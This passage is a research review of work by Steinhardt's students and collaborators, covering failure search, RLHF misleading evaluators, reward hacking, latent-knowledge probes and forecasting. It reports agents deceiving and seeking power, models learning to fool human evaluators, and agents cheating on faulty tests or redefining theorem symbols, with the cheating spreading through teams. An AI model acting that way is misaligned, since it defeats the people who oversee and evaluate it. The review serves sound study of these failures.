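Pan's dissertation reports that agents trained to maximise the games' rewards systematically deceived and sought power, and that simple interventions made them behave better. Better behaviour tends to reduce reward, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) measures this loss. In one game, *Pendragon Rising*, its method cut violations, as counted by a language model, from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. An agent that always took the least harmful action had no violations by the same count.

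The games reward ruthlessness because their writers made it an interesting way to play. An agent that betrays a fictional rival may be responding to the genre, so it is hard to say how far its behavior would carry over to ordinary work. The benchmark is better for comparing ways to restrain an agent than for predicting what an unrestrained agent would do there.

### Searching for failures systematically

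A benchmark can only reveal failures that somebody thought of in advance. Jones tries to overcome this limit by using software to look for failures and describe them before users run into them.

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) applied the idea to systems that turn text into pictures. Many of these systems process prompts with CLIP, a model that converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. If CLIP gives two sentences nearly the same embedding, the system will produce nearly the same picture for both. When the sentences mean different things, at least one of the pictures must be wrong.

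The method, called MultiMon, has three steps:

1. It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, among those that a second language model rates as different in meaning. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
2. It gives these pairs to GPT-4, which describes the general patterns, such as ignoring negation or quantity.
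3. It asks GPT-4 to write new pairs that fit each pattern, and checks whether CLIP confuses those as well.

The first step generates no images, so it takes little compute. GPT-4 found 14 patterns of failure in two collections. When Tong and colleagues asked language models to guess CLIP's failures without showing them any pairs, the models named only 2 of the 14, so finding most of them depended on the search.

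Two of the co-authors then judged actual pictures without knowing which method had produced each prompt. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, against 20% for a version that started from random sentences. About 69% of 27 prompts they had already published also failed on DALL-E 3, a later image generator that processes text differently. A shared component can evidently spread one fault through many products, but the DALL-E 3 result suggests that some faults have a more general cause, perhaps similar training data.

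MultiMon searches only for inputs that a model wrongly treats as the same, so it will miss failures in which the model represents the request correctly but still produces a bad output.

In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for a subtler fault: differences between how models and people interpret words such as "enthusiastic" or "witty". Users put these words in prompts, and developers use similar ones in training. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model edits its own answers to fit written principles and is then trained on the edits. If the model misinterprets a word in those principles, the training will reinforce the misinterpretation.

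Their method, TED, compares two thesauruses. The first records which words have similar effects on the model. To measure the effect of "enthusiastic", for example, Jones and colleagues ask the model for "an enthusiastic article about cats" and keep the result. They then compute how the embedding of the plain prompt "an article about cats" (the numbers that represent it in the model) would have to change to make that same article more likely. This is the gradient of log *p*(*o_w* | *x*) with respect to the embedding of *x*, where *x* is the plain prompt and *o_w* is the article written for the prompt with the word *w* added. They average the gradients over 100 prompts to get a vector for each word. Two words count as similar if their vectors point in almost the same direction, and as opposed if they point in clearly different ones.

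People build the second thesaurus by judging whether, for example, making a text more "enthusiastic" should also make it more "dishonest". Three annotators judged each pair of terms, and only unanimous answers counted. They labeled only 1,260 of the 27,084 possible pairs because the model's own thesaurus had ruled out the rest. TED flags a pair when the two thesauruses disagree, and a final test checks whether the side effect appears in real outputs.

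For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the predicted side effects appeared 79.7% of the time in writing tasks, compared with 48.1% for pairs chosen using the human thesaurus alone. Asking for an "enthusiastic" article made the result more dishonest 97% of the time. One such article, about the James Webb Space Telescope, announced possible signs of life on Mars. When Mistral 7B, another small model, edited answers to support the "value of freedom", a phrase from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, it made them more "manipulative" 85% of the time.

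To produce the 97% figure, GPT-4 compared each enthusiastic article with a plain one and picked the more dishonest, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% of the articles contained lies. TED was much weaker at finding the opposite fault, in which a word fails to have an effect that people expect. Still, it has an advantage as a form of scalable oversight, since people can say what a word should mean without reading thousands of articles to find out how it affected the model's output.

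### Describing differences between sets of text

Zhong's systems also save people from reading large sets of texts. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that describes in words how two such sets differ. GPT-3 first reads five texts from each set and proposes a description, such as "is about sports". It repeats this with different samples until it has 60 candidates. Such small samples can easily mislead GPT-3, so a second model tests each candidate on 400 random pairs, with one text from each set.

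The second model answers yes or no to whether the description fits the first text better than the second text, then answers again with the texts in reverse order. A pair scores 1 if only the correct order gets a yes, 0 if only the wrong order does, and ½ if both orders get the same answer. A description that is right on 240 pairs, wrong on 40 and undecided on 120 scores (240 + 60)/400, or 75%. A description that fits every text equally well scores 50%, even if it is true.

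Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 tasks that had human-written descriptions. A smaller version of GPT-3, used alone, came close to the human description on 7% of them. Training it for the job and adding the second model raised the figure to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%.

The system also found faults in datasets that other researchers were using. One popular dataset for teaching models to recognise subjective writing actually contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. Models trained on a dataset of text messages learned to treat every hyperlink as spam. A model can score well on such data without learning the intended skill, and a supervisor who sees only the score would not know.

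*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that describes how two large sets of text differ. Most such differences are useless, so the user states a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. A description's validity is how often it holds in one set minus how often it holds in the other. If 12% of patients on drug A and 5% on drug B mention paranoia, the validity of "mentions paranoia" is 0.07. Stating the goal made the system propose relevant descriptions 31% more often.

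They also collected 675 problems for such systems, 131 of them about machine learning. Some compare two language models' outputs, and others compare the inputs a model gets right with those it gets wrong. A supervisor could read a few sentences about a model's errors and check each against examples. However, the descriptions only capture correlations. For example, patients on drug A might mention paranoia because doctors prescribe the drug to people who are already paranoid.

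*Beyond One Output* (2026) reports that people who compared models' outputs talked readily about how varied a model's outputs were but had no shared way to measure that variety. They mostly relied on impressions, which some formed after a handful of outputs and others only after hundreds.

### When people are the proxy

All these tools rely on a person being able to recognise a bad output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF weakens that ability. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major conference, in 2025. Jiaxin Wen of Tsinghua University was first author and Steinhardt was fifth of nine, so the paper is weaker evidence of Steinhardt's influence than Pan's or Jones's papers.

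They were concerned that a model rewarded for convincing people may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. They used two tasks. In the first, a model answers a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model writes a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

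| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. On reading tasks, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming tasks, they wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator would think to try. Evaluators failed to catch one wrong program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but they caught the untrained model's wrong attempt at the same problem, which passed 58.3%.

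The evaluators spent at least as much effort on the trained models' programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge some limits, such as using evaluators of similar skill and only two kinds of task.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a much more serious problem in the study's code, which cut the reading passages so short during training that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward only by making its answers sound correct.

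Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, using a newer model and restoring the text that had been cut. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking still didn't return, which makes the original result look fragile. About a third of the problems in the programming task had also been cut short.

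Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the passage imitates a real supervisor who has no time to read it. The second point is somewhat persuasive. But their paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention either feature, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

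The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, but it is still informative because people who were paid to be accurate accepted many more wrong answers from these models. The study doesn't establish how often normal RLHF produces such models. The programming result is probably the more reliable of the two, since most of the problems were intact, although the reward there came from passing only two simple tests.

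### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is still common, but its frequency varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results from the safety company Gray Swan, which ran agents through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Pan and colleagues had predicted that hacking would grow with capability unless developers took countermeasures, and these results suggest that countermeasures can matter more than capability.

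A model that rarely exploits loopholes on one test may do so more often on another. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models hard programming problems and made sure the answers weren't available. Nearly every model still tried to find them, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. Because rates can differ between tests, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them and gives more weight to comparisons within one model family. On one benchmark, for example, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time.

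Agents also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

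An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, probably partly because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents' parameters never changed, so the result resembles Pan's in-context reward hacking, with the team's shared record in place of the social-media replies. The result also means that testing agents one at a time can badly understate how often they will cheat together.

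Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. At Google DeepMind, cheating spread without anyone planting it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

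Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection in some of Vaid's experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. But when the record already showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

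## Students' work on reading model internals and on forecasting

The evaluators in the RLHF study could judge a model only by what it wrote. Collin Burns, Jiahai Feng and Alexander Pan worked with Steinhardt on another source of evidence, the model's activations, which may contain a fact even when the written answer is wrong. Danny Halawi's best-known project with Steinhardt aimed to make language models good at predicting events.

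### Burns's search for latent knowledge

RLHF can reward errors that raters miss, and training a model to imitate people passes on their misconceptions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid both problems by reading the answers to yes-or-no questions from a model's activations, without using any correct answers in training. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

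1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" text and the average "no" activations from every "no" text. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give a probability *p* that the "yes" text is true and a probability *q* that the "no" text is true.

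Training adjusts only the probe, minimising the average of (*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)² over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2², or 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25, so the probe can't achieve a low loss by giving both texts even odds. Rating both texts as certainly false doesn't work either, because the second term is then zero but the first is 1. To answer the question, CCS averages *p* and 1 − *q*, which gives an 85% probability of "yes" in the first case.

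However, swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so the probe sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and his co-authors scored both labellings against the correct answers and kept the better one. They also described a way to choose between them without using those answers.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for ordinary prompting with its answers adjusted to split evenly between the two options. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS did better than guessing, which would score 50%, but worse than a probe trained on the correct answers, which scored 83.7%.

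CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, and a probe trained on Amazon reviews did about as well on unrelated tasks as probes trained on those tasks. This is some evidence that the probe relied on something more general than features specific to one dataset.

The most relevant test for safety used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most models' accuracy held up, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on the same prompts, slightly above its usual 82.1%. The test is limited evidence because Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the falsehoods. They also had no way to test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

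Burns and Haotian Ye of Peking University were joint first authors, and Steinhardt was last author, after Dan Klein. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, provided early resources and suggestions for experiments, according to the acknowledgements. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already posed the general problem in theoretical form as "eliciting latent knowledge".

### Whether the probe finds truth

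CCS assumes that few features of a text other than its truth will give a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give a loss of zero. Suppose a probe gives *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe has learned nothing about truth.

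The proof shows only that such probes exist. CCS might not learn them in practice, either because a probe that reads activations can't represent them or because training favours truth. The Google researchers therefore tested what CCS learned. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many identified the added word every time.

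In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was favourable. The prompt made this more likely by describing Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when her opinion was more emphatic. But when Farquhar and colleagues gave only a general description of Alice's views, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant questions.

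This is a serious objection to using CCS as a lie detector. A supervisor wants to know the model's own conclusions, but a probe might instead detect what some person in the text believes. In ordinary use, that person could be the user or a typical human rater, whose errors the method was meant to avoid.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial fix, which is to group similar activations and normalise each group separately, so that a feature shared by a whole group, such as ending in "Banana", no longer stands out. This can remove distracting features, but it doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from an opinion it attributes to somebody else.

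### Burns's later work at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, Burns moved from probes to training. He was first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for a future AI. Suppose the small model scores 60% on a task, and the large one would score 90% if trained on correct answers. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

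In a paper that Steinhardt did not co-author, Burns and his OpenAI colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

At Anthropic, Burns returned to the idea of consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which trains a model on labels it generates itself. Jiaxin Wen, who had led the RLHF study, was first author, and Burns was eleventh of fifteen.

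ICM gives a set of labels the score *U* = *αP* − *I*. *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions between labels, and *α* sets the balance between them. If the labels mark proposed solutions to mathematics problems as true or false, for example, labels that track correctness will be easy to predict from one another. Labels that were all "true" would also be easy to predict, but they would add contradictions because two different answers to the same problem can't both be right.

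Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the label the model gives the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also accepts some that lower it, though less often as the search goes on, so that it can recover from a poor start.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones in tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics, and better than models trained on crowd workers' labels in a test of which answers are helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. It was about as good on average as a version trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

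They also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. This result fits the objection to CCS. Both methods find a concept that is already prominent in the model, which is useful when that concept is the intended one, but neither method can ensure that it is.

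*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for ICM's success. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, so sets of labels that are more probable under the model have shorter descriptions. A set with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits to describe, whereas one with a probability of about 1 in a million takes 20. Preferring sets with shorter descriptions guards against overfitting, much like preferring a simple curve to one that passes through every point. The guarantee depends on the quality of the prior, so it offers little protection if the model has learned a popular misconception.

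### Feng's binding results and propositional probes

Feng studied how a model keeps track of several facts at once. For example, a model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok." has to connect each city with the right person. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt found that the activations for "Alice" and "Paris" contain matching components, which they call binding IDs, and that those for "Bob" and "Bangkok" contain a different matching pair. When they altered the activations to swap the binding IDs, the model answered as though Alice lived in Bangkok. Changing the proposed mechanism and seeing the answer change is stronger evidence than a correlation.

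Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used this result to read whole facts from activations in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025). A set of probes first detects individual items, such as the name "Greg" or the occupation "nurse". A second step then pairs items whose binding components match, giving a statement such as "Greg works as a nurse". The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish.

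They then tested three situations in which models give answers that don't fit the text: hidden instructions in the prompt, backdoors planted in training, and gender stereotypes. In the last case, a model might read that a woman is a physicist and still answer as if she were the nurse. In all three, the facts read from the activations matched the text more closely than the model's answers did. This is useful for monitoring, but the probes cover only the kinds of facts the researchers chose beforehand, and a text's literal content is much easier to check than a model's plans.

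### LatentQA and Transluce

Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt developed LatentQA, which doesn't need the fixed list of facts. Instead, a second language model, the decoder, answers ordinary questions about the first model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how they train the decoder. A commercial model writes prompts that give the first model some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, and writes questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers record the first model's activations as it processes each prompt, then train the decoder to answer the questions correctly from the activations. For example, if the prompt tells the first model to talk like a pirate, the decoder should be able to name the persona without seeing the prompt.

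Earlier methods put activations into a language model that had not been trained to interpret them. Training a decoder to do so fixes this mismatch, but the decoder may not generalise to attributes unlike those in its training data. A hidden goal that arose by accident could easily be one of these. The decoder might also answer correctly from its own knowledge instead of from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this second problem.

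LatentQA is linked fairly directly to work at Transluce, where Dami Choi and colleagues, including Steinhardt, trained a decoder to describe what a model has inferred about its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) cites that work as an application of LatentQA and criticises applications up to then as too narrow. It trains decoders on a wider range of tasks and uses tests that differ much more from the training data. The general idea has therefore spread beyond Steinhardt's group. Pan's original paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, over a year after its release.

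### Senior authorship outside the group

Steinhardt was also last author on two influential 2023 papers whose first authors were not his students. Both are on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network learned to represent numbers as angles and add them with trigonometric identities. They measured how much of this method was present during training and found that it grew steadily well before the sudden improvement. An abrupt change in behaviour can thus have a gradual cause, which matters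 for the phase transitions in Pan's reward-hacking experiments. But the researchers had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure. Nanda had also published much of the analysis online with Tom Lieberum in August 2022, without Steinhardt as an author, so Steinhardt probably did more to develop the work than to start it.

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, studied the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model correctly predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others make the model less likely to choose the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. When the researchers disabled the heads that do the copying,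 backup heads did some of it instead, so removing a component can understate its importance. Explaining this one narrow skill took a great deal of effort. Much of the project took place at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood was also an author, and it isn't clear how he and Steinhardt divided the supervision.

### Halawi's forecasting system

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could answer questions whose answers nobody yet knew. They built a three-stage system around GPT-4. Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han shared first authorship, and Steinhardt was last author.

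In the search stage, a model breaks the question into smaller ones and uses them to search for news articles. A question about an election, for instance, might lead to searches about polls, campaign finances and the economy. Another model discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest.

In the reasoning stage, GPT-4 reads up to 15 summaries, lists arguments for and against the event, weighs them and gives a probability. It then checks that probability against how often similar events have happened. The researchers also trained a second version of GPT-4 on examples in which the system's forecasts had beaten the human crowd's. To discourage overconfidence, they excluded examples in which the two forecasts differed by more than 15 percentage points.

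Finally, the system collects three forecasts from each version and takes a trimmed mean, an average that reduces the effect of extreme values.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Exaggerating a forecast makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30.

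The test had 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all published after the models' training data ended. For each simulated forecast, the system could search only for articles published up to the forecast's date.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Best model without the system | 0.208 |
| System without search or extra training | 0.206 |
| System with search but no extra training | 0.186 |
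| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Crowd and system combined | 0.146 |

The full system closed about half the gap between an unaided model and the crowd, and most of that gain came from access to news articles. The crowd is hard to match because its combined forecast usually beats those of its individual members. The system's worst flaw was that it rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence was decisive. Halawi and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the models' safety training.

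They also report that the system beat the crowd, scoring 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247, when it forecast only under favourable conditions: an uncertain crowd, an early date and at least five relevant articles. The claim is true but modest, because these conditions covered 22% of forecasts and neither score was much better than the 0.250 earned by always answering 50%. The combined forecast is of more practical interest, because a small improvement on a good crowd suggests that the system had some information the crowd lacked.

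### AI forecasting in late 2026

AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus, one of the platforms Halawi used. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. These are head-to-head points, not Brier scores. The latest contest was effectively a tie, since chance could easily produce a difference that small (*p* = 0.935).

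Four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot. Adding more bots to a team didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so the gains from averaging forecasts depend heavily on whose forecasts are included.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Results on another test, ForecastBench, are consistent with AI having matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. But the Forecasting Research Institute cautions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate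 from them.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander judges that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Most of the leading AI forecasters are specialised systems built around a model, as Halawi's was, though Alexander puts general models only about six months behind. He is less sure how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Governments and companies often need answers to such questions before they act, but the answers are harder to score because only one of the possible election results will happen.
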